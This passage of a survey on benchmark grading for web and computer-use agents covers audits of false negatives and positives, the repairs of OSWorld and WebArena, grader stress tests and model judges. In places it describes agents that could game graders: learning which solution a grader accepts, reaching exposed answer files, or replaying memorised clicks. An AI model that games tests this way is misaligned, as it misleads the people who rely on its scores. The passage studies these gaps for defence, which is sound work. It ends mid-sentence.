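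### Every failure on WebArena-Lite

WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 once on each task in each of four settings. The agent had a limit of 15 or 25 steps and kept structured notes on its progress. In two of the settings, it also received written guidance on navigating the sites. The original WebArena grader judged each attempt, and people then reviewed every failure.

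| Setting | Passes by the grader | Successes after review | Failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, notes | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 of 116 (7.8%) |
| 15 steps, notes and guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 of 116 (10.3%) |
| 25 steps, notes | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 of 122 (11.5%) |
| 25 steps, notes and guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 of 114 (10.5%) |

Review raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Across the four settings, the reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%. This is lower than the 5 in 23 that Dong and colleagues found on WebArena, but within the wide interval around that figure.

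The reviewers overturned a failure only if the recording or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. They gave most weight to the state of the site, then to screenshots, and least to the agent's own notes. They accepted answers in a different format, harmless extra text, a different order when the task specified none, and changes to the site that the grader had missed. They did not accept half-finished work. In one task, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran it, so the attempt remained a failure even though the agent's notes recorded substantial progress.

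One group of corrections is more debatable. Gan and colleagues list, among the common causes, correct results followed by a stop or answer action that the harness could not use. In one attempt, the agent worked out that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and twenty-four minutes, but then issued its final action in an invalid format. A customer whose software could not parse that reply would not have received the answer, so a reader interested in delivered results may want to count such attempts as failures, which would make the correction smaller.

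The corrections also change comparisons between settings. By the grader's count, the agent with notes alone had six fewer successes with 25 steps than with 15. After review, the difference was one. At 15 steps, guidance had no effect by the grader's count but added three successes after review. These changes show that a grader can reject more successes in one setting than in another, and so create or hide a difference of several points. They don't establish that guidance helps, since the paired tests after review gave p-values of 0.549 at 15 steps and 0.392 at 25.

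The study has weaknesses that could bias its result in either direction. Gan and colleagues sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer but did not report how often the reviewers agreed. They also suspect that at least one task started with data left over from the previous attempt.

### From the measured score to the true one

A short formula shows what such an audit implies for a published score. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of true successes that the grader accepts, and f the share of true failures that it accepts. In the earlier terms, 1 − s is the false negative rate and f is the false positive rate. The grader's passes consist of accepted successes and accepted failures, so the measured rate m is

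m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Moving f to the left gives m − f = (s − f)·p, and therefore

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

The correction requires s to be larger than f. If a grader accepted successes and failures equally often, its score would contain no information about the agent.

In the last setting in the table, m is 51/165, or 30.9%. If all 51 passes were deserved, f is 0 and s is 51/63, or 81.0%, because the grader accepted 51 of the 63 real successes. The formula then gives 0.309/0.810 = 38.2%, which is Gan and colleagues' corrected rate.

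But nobody reviewed the 51 passes. If x of them were undeserved, the number of true successes is 63 − x, and both rates change:

s = (51 − x) / (63 − x)
f = x / (102 + x)

| Undeserved passes (x) | Successes accepted (s) | Failures accepted (f) | True success rate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 0% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 2.9% | 36.4% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 5.6% | 34.5% |
| 12 | 76.5% | 10.5% | 30.9% |

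If the reviewers judged the failures correctly, the corrected score of 38.2% is an upper limit, because the 51 passes were not checked and some may be undeserved. If 12 were undeserved, the original score of 30.9% would be correct. That seems like a lot, at nearly a quarter of the passes, but even six would halve the correction. Checking the passes would have taken less than half as many reviews as checking the 114 failures.

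Carrying s over from one agent to another is also risky. If f is 0 throughout, s ranges from 75.4% to 84.5% across the four settings, even though the model, tasks and grader are the same. Applying the highest value to the setting with 43 passes would predict 51 true successes, but the reviewers found 57. A grader that expects a bare number, for example, will wrongly fail more successes from an agent that tends to answer in full sentences.

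False positives occur in these benchmarks. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, counts 176 WebArena tasks whose grader only looks for required phrases and 45 that require an exact match. If the required phrase is "$40", a reply of "either $40 or $60" would pass. Data left by earlier attempts can also cause false positives. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of how web agents should represent pages, traced six of its recorded successes to such data, though it found none among 37 WebArena attempts.

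*Veritas* (2026) examined grading programs directly and confirmed by running them that 27 of 82 graders in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam accept a wrong result or reject a correct one. The share of faulty graders can't be used as an estimate of f, however, because agents may rarely produce the result that exposes a fault. Measuring f requires reviewing real attempts, and reviewers can also be too generous. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues disputed 8 of 30 sampled attempts that human annotators had labelled successful.

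### Whether errors matter more near 100%

A common argument is that grader errors did little harm while agents were weak and become serious as scores approach 100%. The formula shows that this is true of false negatives and the reverse of the truth for false positives. Take a hypothetical grader that accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures:

| True success rate | Measured rate | Recorded failures that are wrong | Recorded passes that are wrong |
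|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.0% | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32.1% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72.1% | 0.1% |

When an agent is strong, most grading errors are successes marked as failures, because the agent has few true failures that the grader could pass by mistake. The grader rejects a fixed share of successes, so even a perfect agent would score only 95%. At a true success rate of 98%, nearly three quarters of the recorded failures are actually successes, and a developer who studied them to improve the agent would mostly be looking at grading errors.

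If two agents face the same s and f, the measured gap between their success rates is the true gap multiplied by s − f, here 0.9, whatever those rates are. A true gap of 8 points between 90% and 98% becomes 7.2. Grading errors distort comparisons of failure rates much more. The better agent actually fails one fifth as often as the other (2% against 10%), but the grader records it as failing about half as often (6.8% against 14%). This matters to someone deciding whether an agent can run without supervision, because they care about the failure rate, which a grader distorts most when success rates are high.

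The first half of the argument, that errors matter little at low scores, is also doubtful. The agents in Gan and colleagues' audit scored around 30%, but the grader missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of their real successes.

The calculation also treats s as constant, although graders' errors concentrate in particular tasks. If graders reject every reasonable solution on 5% of the tasks, the best possible score is 95%. If they accept only one of several reasonable solutions to a task, an agent can still pass by choosing that one. An agent trained against the same graders may learn which solution they accept, which would raise its score without making its work any better for users.

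### The repair of OSWorld

The maintainers of OSWorld spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024. Even so, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that around ten people later spent about two months repairing the benchmark to address about 300 reported issues. Many of the reports came from organisations that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance.

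Some tasks were out of date. Speedtest.net, for example, had dropped the CSV download that one task relied on. Other sites had changed their page structure or begun blocking automated visitors. XLANG Lab rewrote some checks to compare page addresses instead of page structure, and replaced some heavily protected sites with equivalent ones. It also extended the booking windows in some tasks from four months to eight or more, and marked the tasks most likely to change again.

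Other failures arose during setup, before the agent had done anything. In one task, the agent must paste a screenshot at the cursor. The harness prepares the document by pressing the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else. The repaired harness waits for files to finish opening.

Many of the remaining problems were grading rules that were narrower than the request. One task asks the agent to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double spacing, and a sensible person might or might not also change the empty line between them. Another asks the agent to join two CSV files without saying what to do with the second header row. The graders should now accept each reasonable version. XLANG Lab also found "impossible" tasks that agents could complete, such as changing the VS Code background by installing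 an extension.

The repair made many comparisons more tolerant. Graders now allow a range of shades when a task asks for a colour, ignore a currency sign that does not affect a cell's value, and disregard small visual differences between PDF images. One comparison function for text documents now returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of only pass or fail. Where possible, XLANG Lab changed the grader rather than the instruction, to preserve continuity in scores. When an instruction was too vague, the lab added details such as "using only GIMP's built-in features".

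Most of these changes make graders accept more results, and each tolerance can also let in some wrong ones. The companies reporting errors have much more reason to report an unfair failure of their own agent than an undeserved pass, so the repair probably reduced false negatives more than false positives. Dong and colleagues still found 8 false negatives among 57 failures in the repaired version of OSWorld.

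XLANG Lab also complains that people who find an error often fix their own copy without reporting it, and that some alter tasks to get a higher score. Private corrections are not necessarily self-serving. *Surfer 2* changed one WebArena reference answer from 24 orders to 21 and corrected the spelling of "cancelled" in another task. But if two groups correct WebArena separately, their scores come from different tests. XLANG Lab now runs submitted agents itself for its verified leaderboard.

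### The repair of WebArena

The audit behind *WebArena Verified* covered every WebArena task and mainly targeted free-text matching. One task is to find the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. According to *Data Schema Changes*, part of ServiceNow's documentation for the new version, agents read "full address" differently. The revised task requires a name, a state and a postal code, each in its own field.

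The same example shows why a failed match does not prove a false negative. The agent's answer, as quoted by ServiceNow, named one airport, Buffalo-Niagara, and gave its address in a long sentence. The structured answer in the documentation lists two airports. Compared with that reference, the agent's answer was incomplete as well as awkwardly formatted, so a better text comparison should still reject it.

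The WebArena-Verified grader converts values to a standard form before comparing them. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent reports monthly order counts under "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The grader converts these to full month names and accepts the answer. Similar rules cover dates, currencies and coordinates. These rules replace both the search for phrases and the language model that judged some answers in the original WebArena, so the same reply always receives the same verdict.

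Some of the changes address false positives. In the original benchmark, an agent asked to retrieve a figure could pass just by opening the right page. An agent that ran out of steps on the right page could also pass without declaring the task finished. The new version requires the agent to state whether it was retrieving data, changing something or navigating, and whether it succeeded. For navigation and site changes, the grader also checks the network record described earlier.

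These statements create a new way to fail. An agent may open exactly the page the user wanted but fail the task because it labeled the task as retrieval instead of navigation, even though the user has no use for the label. ServiceNow regards the label as evidence that the agent understood the request, which is reasonable only when the instruction makes the distinction clear.

The new graders reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent tested. If that is a relative reduction, most false negatives remained. The estimate also may not hold for other agents, since errors varied considerably between settings in Gan and colleagues' audit.

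Readers need to know which version of the repaired benchmark produced a score, because "Hard" refers to a subset of 137 tasks in the paper and one of 258 in the documentation. The software stores a checksum of the grader's code and another of the task data with each result. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does, so two groups can compare checksums to confirm that they used the same tests.

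### Errors that remain in the tasks

After the July 2025 repair, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, reviewed the 361 OSWorld tasks that most evaluators use. One reviewer inspected every task, and a second checked a random sample. Epoch AI concluded that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which it considers typical of AI benchmarks.

Some of these errors make a correct attempt fail. One task asks for the median price in a table and has a reference answer of 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. Another asks for rental cars in Boston "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the grader also requires noon as the time on both days. Other errors let a poor attempt pass. In one task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom is below 260%, so an agent that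 shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass.

The 10% is a share of tasks, so it isn't comparable to the share of wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues measured. A faulty grader can still give correct verdicts, as when the spreadsheet grader passes an agent that zooms out to 150%. The count also depends on how much guessing a task can fairly require. One instruction asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One reviewer found this ambiguous, while the other thought it clearly meant aligning the text. Epoch AI based its percentages on the cases where the two reviewers agreed.

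When an agent scores highly, faults in 10% of tasks could explain a large share of its failures. The agent that Kumar and colleagues tested failed 71 of the 361 tasks. If all 36 or so faulty tasks had wrongly been graded as failures, they would account for about half of that total. The real share must be lower, because some faults favour the agent and others may not have changed the verdict in that run.

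The tasks also change over time. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had changed about another 10% of the instructions since the repair, and that about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. A score increase of a few points between two dates may therefore come from changes in the tasks as well as from better agents.

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has already raised similar objections to the graders of two OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The paper comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and builds its own graders for computer-use agents. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that existing graders are inadequate, which is a reason to look closely at the paper's examples.

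In task 010, the agent reads emails, picks out an approval letter from among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. The grader compares the result with one reference file and gives 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues report that a leading model scored 0 on the public leaderboard while two weaker models scored 1, which they call a ranking inversion. A stronger model can make a mistake that a weaker one avoids, so the inversion alone isn't evidence of a wrong verdict. Checking the verdicts would require reading the three checklists. The complaint about lost partial credit is sounder, especially for training, because a model learns little from a single zero for dozens of steps. But a task with a single comparison is unusual for OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks typically have many checkpoints.

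Task 018 asks the agent to schedule a meeting using email and a calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an attempt with a minor formatting variation or a small timing offset scores zero, the same as doing nothing. Rejecting a harmless difference in formatting would be a false negative. But if the participants agreed on ten o'clock and the agent booked a quarter past, a failing grade is correct.

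## Stress tests of graders and environments

An audit of recorded attempts can find only the grading errors that agents happened to trigger, and its reviewers must first work out what the right verdict was. A stress test avoids both limits. The tester damages a correct result in a known way and runs the grader on it, so the right verdict is known in advance. Software engineers call this mutation testing and use it to check whether a program's tests would detect a bug. A stress test shows what a grader can miss, but not how often the grader is wrong in practice.

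### One wrong number in 38 documents

Shi and colleagues used coding models to write 603 programmatic graders. All 603 passed the standard check on a new grader, which is that it gives full marks to the reference answer. This check is weak because a program that gave everything full marks would also pass. The researchers therefore took 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each finished document, the kind of error that would make a financial memo worthless.

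No grader failed its corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 deducted between 0.4% and 10.7%.

A grader that gave full marks either had no check on the number or had one too loose to notice the change. A grader that made a small deduction did notice, but the check counted for little in a weighted average. A made-up grader for a financial memo shows how this happens:

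| Check | Weight | Correct memo | Memo with wrong net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file opens and has every section | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| The supporting table matches the ledger | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| The charts and formatting are right | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| The headline net profit is right | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | | **1.00** | **0.95** |
| **Score with a mandatory check on net profit** | | **1.00** | **0** |

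The weighted score is R = Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of check i and cᵢ is 1 if the memo passes it and 0 if not. A failed check lowers R only by its own weight. With 250 equally weighted checks, a single failure would lower the score by 0.4%.

A mandatory check, which Shi and colleagues call a hard gate, multiplies the whole sum:

R = g · Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here g is 1 if the net profit is right and 0 otherwise, so good formatting cannot make up for a wrong figure. But the gate works only if the grader detects the error. It could have corrected the scores from the 13 graders that made a deduction, but not those from the 25 that made none.

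A gate brings back the drawbacks of binary completion. One faulty check, such as one that accepts "$1,200,000" but rejects "$1.2 million", fails a correct memo, and an agent in training gets no credit for partial success. Shi and colleagues recommend using gates for the pass or fail verdict and the finer scores for training.

Scale AI's commercial interest is less of a concern here, because the poor result is for graders that it generated itself. The figures describe graders that a model wrote in bulk and nobody had yet corrected. Hand-written graders may do better, but they would need the same test to show it. That test and the opposite one, which submits no work, both take little effort to run. Shi and colleagues report that weak graders can score a blank template or an unedited original file above 80%.

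### Correct work with something extra

Wrong numbers and missing work are the obvious faults to plant. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, also planted unrequested changes. AppWorld tests agents on simulated everyday apps that they operate through APIs, and WorkArena tests them on browser tasks in ServiceNow.

For each test, Abrich made one edit to the benchmark's own reference solution, ran the edited version through the benchmark's normal actions and scored the result with the unmodified grader. Abrich counted a pass as wrong only if a separate query of the saved data confirmed that the edit had done harm. This check was necessary because an edit that repeats an action often has no further effect.

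| Planted fault | Wrong passes in AppWorld | Wrong passes in WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing work or a wrong value | 0 of 168 | 0 of 93 |
| An unrequested change | 6 of 48 | 36 of 36 |

One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. A run that sent one of them twice passed, because the grader matched each new request to a coworker but never counted the requests. The other faulty grader passed a run in which the agent added the same song to a queue twice. Abrich added one counting rule to each grader, and the repaired versions rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs. In another 33 of the 48 runs, the grader passed the repeated action, but the repeat had added nothing to the database.

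WorkArena checks for extra changes with a script in the web page that sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the grader reads it. When Abrich ran the grader after every step instead of once at the end, it caught 16 of 24 extra edits. A repaired version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs it judged that had extra edits, and accepted all 12 correct runs.

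In the audit of recorded failures described earlier, Dong and colleagues found no false negatives among 24 WorkArena attempts. A grader can thus appear free of false negatives and still have a serious problem with false positives.

These counts are not error rates, because Abrich read each grader's code before choosing the edits, and the differences between the table's rows partly reflect where Abrich looked. Agents sometimes repeat payment requests without prompting. Of the 249 published AppWorld runs that made such a request, 29 sent an identical one again. All 29 had failed anyway, so the gap produced no undeserved pass in that set.

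If a tester plants only faults, a grader that rejects everything gets a perfect result. *NFTBench* (2026), a benchmark of 213 tasks with digital tokens on a blockchain, therefore also runs legal alternatives, meaning acceptable routes that differ from the reference solution. It reports both the share of these that the grader wrongly rejects and the share of 1,357 planted faults that the grader catches. Shi and colleagues could have done the same with memos that state the right profit in another format.

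### Faults planted in the grader's own code

A tester can also damage the grader and test whether anyone would notice. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Junjie Chen does this to the grader of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. The grader compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces and checks the agent's messages to the customer for required phrases.

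Chen's test suite has five invariants, which are properties that should hold for any task:

1. Running the grader does not change the state it is grading.
2. Running it twice in a row gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
3. The verdict on an attempt does not depend on which attempts the grader judged before it.
4. If the grader crashes partway through, it restores the state and reports the crash.
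5. After the agent's last step, the environment still holds exactly what the agent left, with no actions added to the record.

A grader could have all five of these properties and still give wrong verdicts, for example by passing every attempt. Three controls with known answers test whether its verdicts are correct. The grader must fail an agent that does nothing or that says the required words without doing the work. It must pass the reference solution and a correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling.

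Chen then wrote 21 faulty versions of the grader, three for each of seven classes of defect, and tried them on three targets: τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain. In six of the 63 combinations, Chen's probes could not show that the faulty grader behaved differently from the original. The table covers the other 57.

| Defect | Combinations detected |
|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 of 9 |
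| Restores the database only if no error occurs | 9 of 9 |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | 9 of 9 |
| Gives verdicts that depend on earlier attempts | 9 of 9 |
| Passes everything | 6 of 9 |
| Ignores the database | 7 of 7 |
| Demands an exact match of wording | 5 of 5 |
| **Total** | **54 of 57** |

Counting the six unresolved combinations as well, the suite detected 56 of 63. It raised no alarm on the undamaged grader.

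All three misses come from the same faulty version, which suppresses internal errors. The fourth invariant deliberately crashes the grader and checks what happens next. Because this version suppresses the crash, the check reports that it does not apply. The suite also missed a defect outside the seven classes, in which a grader accepts an answer because the required number appears inside a longer one, such as 40 inside 400. The controls include correct answers with unusual spellings but no nearly correct answers.

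The same person designed the faults and the checks, so the result of 54 of 57 describes this collection fairly but is a poor guide to defects nobody has thought of. The checks also need an environment where an outsider can construct the correct final state. Chen tried to apply them to AppWorld but could not, because it creates that state only during its own run.

### Graders that alter what they read

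The first defect in the table is in τ-bench's original grader. The grader finds the expected contents of the database by resetting it and running the reference solution, but never restores the agent's version.

In the banking example, suppose the agent has sent $40 to Dana Reyes instead of Dana Ruiz. The grader records the agent's ledger, resets the bank, sends $40 to Dana Ruiz to produce a correct ledger, and compares the two. It correctly fails the agent. But the bank now contains the grader's payment to Dana Ruiz, so grading the attempt a second time will pass the agent.

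τ-bench's own software uses the first verdict, so this fault does not affect it. Chen's harness graded each attempt again after the session had ended, and so it read the reference solution. Across 4,320 attempts it recorded a success rate of 94.3%. Chen then repeated each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database, and the rate fell to 65.5%.

Correcting the fault lowered scores by 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, and changed the agents' order. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place with 98.0% to third with 64.4%, while Qwen3.7-Plus rose from second to first with 73.1%. The original 0.3-point gap between the two was within the margin of error, but the corrected gap of 8.8 points is outside it, so the fault hid a real difference between the agents on these tasks.

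Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a related problem in AppWorld. They reran the recorded code of 71 failed attempts and checked whether each rerun matched the archived printed output, database changes and verdict. With the random numbers controlled, 68 reruns matched on all three.

For this comparison, Liu and Lu exported the database before running the grader. Exporting it afterwards would have reduced the number of matches from 68 to 58, because AppWorld's grader, when it runs in the same process as the simulated apps, points some of the program's references to the input database instead of the one the agent changed. The agent's data is still there, but software that looks up the current database gets the wrong one. When Liu and Lu exported from the original database object instead, all ten affected attempts matched the archive again.

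They found no evidence that AppWorld had returned a wrong grade or destroyed the agent's data. The fault affects programs that read the database after grading, such as a tool that exports results or replays a failure. The study covers only one old version of AppWorld. In both cases, the precaution is to save a copy of the end state before grading or to run the grader in a separate process on such a copy.

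### A script that never looks at the screen

A grader could pass all these tests and still give a misleading success rate if the environment is flawed. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* with a script of about one megabyte. They ran a strong model on a benchmark and saved the clicks and keystrokes from one successful attempt at each task. The script repeats those actions in the same order without receiving any screenshots.

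| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

MobileWorld is a benchmark of 201 Android tasks, and the figures cover the 96 that the researchers could run reliably. The researchers' own benchmark, DigiWorld, changes the starting state from one attempt to the next. OSWorld and MobileWorld are static environments, where each task always begins from the same state.

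A short proof shows why the script succeeds on static benchmarks. Let pᵢ be the probability that the source model completes task i in one attempt. The model attempts each task k times independently, and the script keeps one successful recording if there is one.

1. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The script therefore has a recording with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
2. If it has a recording, the replay is certain to succeed. The task starts from the same state, and in a deterministic environment the same actions lead to the same end state. The grader then reads what it read before and returns the same verdict.
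3. If it has no recording, it fails.

The script's chance of completing task i is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaged over N tasks, its expected success rate is

(1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

This is also the definition of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks.

Take a task that the model completes 30% of the time. After five attempts,

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.168 = 0.832

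The script completes the task 83% of the time, even though it can't see the screen and copies a model that usually fails. With 20 attempts, the success rate is 99.9%. For any task the model can complete at all, the script's success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

The gain comes only from tasks on which the model is inconsistent. If a model always completes the same 30% of tasks and never completes the rest, its script will score 30% however many attempts it draws on. This may partly explain why the script gained so little on OSWorld, where half a percentage point is about two tasks and the result is effectively a tie. Real benchmarks are also not fully deterministic. A page that loads slowly can put a recorded click in the wrong place, and some OSWorld tasks use live websites. On MobileWorld, the script gained 8.8 points, or about eight tasks.

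The graders are correct in all of these cases. When the script completes the banking task, Dana Ruiz has the $40, so a grader that reads the ledger is right to pass it. But most people who read a success rate want to know whether the agent can send money in general, and a static environment provides no evidence of that. The recorded clicks might select the second name in the contact list, in which case they would pay someone else if a new contact moved Dana Ruiz to third place. More accurate grading can't reveal this weakness, because every run starts from the same state, in which the clicks work.

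The experiment shows that a high score on a static benchmark can't by itself rule out memorisation. This matters more if a developer has trained the model on the same tasks or on recordings of them. The experiment doesn't show that Claude or Gemini had memorised the tasks. The script had already made graded attempts at the tasks on which it was later scored, an advantage that a model under test should not have. D'Oro and colleagues still regard static benchmarks as useful collections of tasks but argue that the environments need rebuilding.

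They also object to reporting pass@k for computer-use agents at all. The measure comes from code generation, where a developer can produce five programs, test each one separately and keep the one that works. A customer can't discard a failed bank transfer in the same way, because the agent may already have sent $40 to the wrong person. The success rate of a single attempt is therefore the figure that matters to the customer.

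### Five principles for environments

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for building environments and call them PRISM, after the initials:

- Privileged verification: the grader checks the software's internal state wherever possible.
- Realistic environments: the apps look and behave like real ones and are about as complex.
- Integrity-checked configurations: a program confirms that each version of a task is possible, consistent with the rest of the data and not already done at the start.
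- Sandboxed execution: the environment depends on nothing outside itself and can return to any chosen starting state.
- Multifactorial variability: the data, the appearance and the starting screen vary independently of one another.

DigiWorld's developers judged that none of ten well-known benchmarks meets all five criteria. They gave OSWorld full marks for verification, realism and sandboxing, partial marks for integrity checks, and none for variability. The sandboxing mark looks generous, since OSWorld includes tasks on live websites. They gave their own DigiWorld full marks on all five criteria. Its realism mark is also debatable, because the criteria give only partial credit to purpose-built apps that don't copy real products, and the developers describe DigiWorld's apps as purpose-built.

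DigiWorld has 15 Android apps, including a bank, an email program and a ride-hailing service. Its 387 scenarios are templates such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". Filling in the blanks gives over 4,300 specific tasks. Each app also has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. The banking task might begin with three contacts or fifty, in light or dark colours, on the home page or in the settings. Multiplying the numbers of tasks, data sets, themes and starting screens gives about 4.3 million combinations. Not every task fits every set of data, and the published count of verified configurations is just over 3.2 million.

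Nobody could check that many by hand, so DigiWorld filters them with three programs before any agent runs:

- The coherence check fills in references from the actual database. For example, a new message in the email app comes from someone who is already in the contact list.
- The feasibility check rejects impossible tasks, such as a $200 transfer from an account that holds $150.
- The triviality filter runs the grader on the untouched starting state and drops the configuration if it already passes.

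The triviality filter is a stress test that uses an agent that does nothing. It catches graders that pass a task before any work is done, but not graders that overlook extra changes. AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), an article based on a talk by D'Oro, gives a short example of a payment grader that passes an attempt if any new payment has the right amount, recipient and status, so an agent that paid twice would pass. The example may differ from DigiWorld's code, but it has the same gap that Abrich found in AppWorld.

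The replay script's 6.9% on DigiWorld comes from simple navigation tasks, such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place whatever the data. The script fails almost completely at tasks that involve searching or filtering, so variation defeats blind replay. Variation gives less protection against an agent that has trained on DigiWorld, because the 15 apps and 387 templates stay the same, and such an agent could learn where each app keeps its transfer form. AI Engineer notes that the result concerns only this exploit and does not show that the benchmark is immune to others.

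Varying the environment also shows how sensitive an agent is to changes that shouldn't matter. The researchers compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect. For Claude Opus 4.6, changing the theme moved the success rate up or down by 16 points on average, and changing the starting screen moved it by 14. Part of this is chance, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time in the same configuration. When the researchers corrected for chance in a related calculation with three attempts per configuration, the typical variation between versions of a task fell from about 19 points to 5. The paper also proposes confidence intervals that account for such variation.

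Other groups can repeat a measurement exactly even when the configurations vary. Because DigiWorld can reset to any chosen configuration, an evaluator can draw a few thousand at random, publish the list afterwards and give every agent the same ones. Each task then needs more than one run.

### Changes in the middle of a task

In DigiWorld, the starting state varies, but nothing changes on its own once the agent has begun. In real software, data can change while the agent is working. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents environments in which a record changes after the agent has seen it. In one task, the agent has to book a clinic appointment at a suitable location, and the session's location changes before the agent confirms. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 attempts when the app gave no notice of the change, and in 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the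 new location.

An environment that changes during a task can fail in more ways than a static one. If the location changed before the agent saw the old one, or if the new page never reached the model, a failed booking would not show whether the agent checks for changes. Kadu and colleagues therefore test each environment before using it. The change must happen once, at the right moment, and affect only the intended record. A scripted agent that follows a correct route must succeed, and a deliberately careless one must fail. The grader must also reject known corruptions and accept valid controls.

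After the experiments, the researchers corrupted the stored records of attempts and ran the whole evaluation on them. It caught all 26 corrupted records that followed from the published rules, but only 25 of 39 in a second set that came from outside the project. Simple checks of the logs caught just 4 of those 39. The evaluation's drop from 100% to 64% is a reason for caution about every detection rate in this field. Chen and Abrich both designed their own faults, so their figures might also fall if someone else chose the faults.

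### Keeping the grader and the answers out of reach

The faults described so far were accidents of design that the agents did not exploit. Audits, including one by Shi and colleagues, have also found graders and answer files that the agent can access, which can let it pass without doing the task. To prevent this, the grader should run on a machine or in a process that the agent can't access, and the reference answers should stay elsewhere until the agent has stopped, as they do in Claw-Eval. The evidence that the grader checks needs the same protection, but REAL keeps it in browser storage, which lacks that protection.

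Isolation also protects the environment's state from the grader. A grader that runs in a separate process on a saved copy can't overwrite the agent's ledger, as τ-bench's grader did, or redirect later reads to the wrong database, as AppWorld's did.

However, isolating the grader can't fix a bad grading rule. In the AppWorld example, the agent sends the duplicate payment request through the ordinary payment app, without touching the grader or an answer file. Even a perfectly isolated grader will pass it if the grader does not count requests.

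## Model judges compared with oracle graders

Developers write an oracle grader's rule before the agent starts, so the rule covers only what they foresaw. A model judge instead infers the task's requirements from the instruction and uses the record of the attempt to assess whether the agent met them. One judge can therefore grade any number of tasks without new code, including tasks on websites whose databases outsiders can't read. However, it usually has to rely on screenshots, and it may grade the same attempt differently the next time.

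### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The judge works in three steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists the key points that a successful attempt must satisfy. For "Send $40 to Dana Ruiz", these would be the recipient, the amount and the submission of the transfer.
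2. The model summarises each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Screenshots at or above a set threshold go on to the next step.
3. The model receives the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

The selection step is a compromise between giving the judge only the last screenshot and giving it every screenshot. A judge that sees only the last one can miss a price filter that the agent set twenty steps earlier. If it receives all of them, it has to find the important ones, and OpenAI's Operator agent often produced more than 100 in one attempt. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge uses as many screenshots as it can, and its agreement with people fell sharply as Operator's attempts grew longer, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

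At least two people labelled each attempt by six agents. WebJudge, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with their labels on 85.7% of attempts, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 percentage points on average. Some gaps were larger. People gave Claude Computer Use 3.7 a success rate of 56.3%, while WebJudge gave it 47.3%. For Operator, the two rates differed by only 3 points, even though WebJudge and the people disagreed on 16.3% of its attempts, because the attempts WebJudge wrongly passed mostly offset those it wrongly failed.

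### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, asks a separate question for each requirement:

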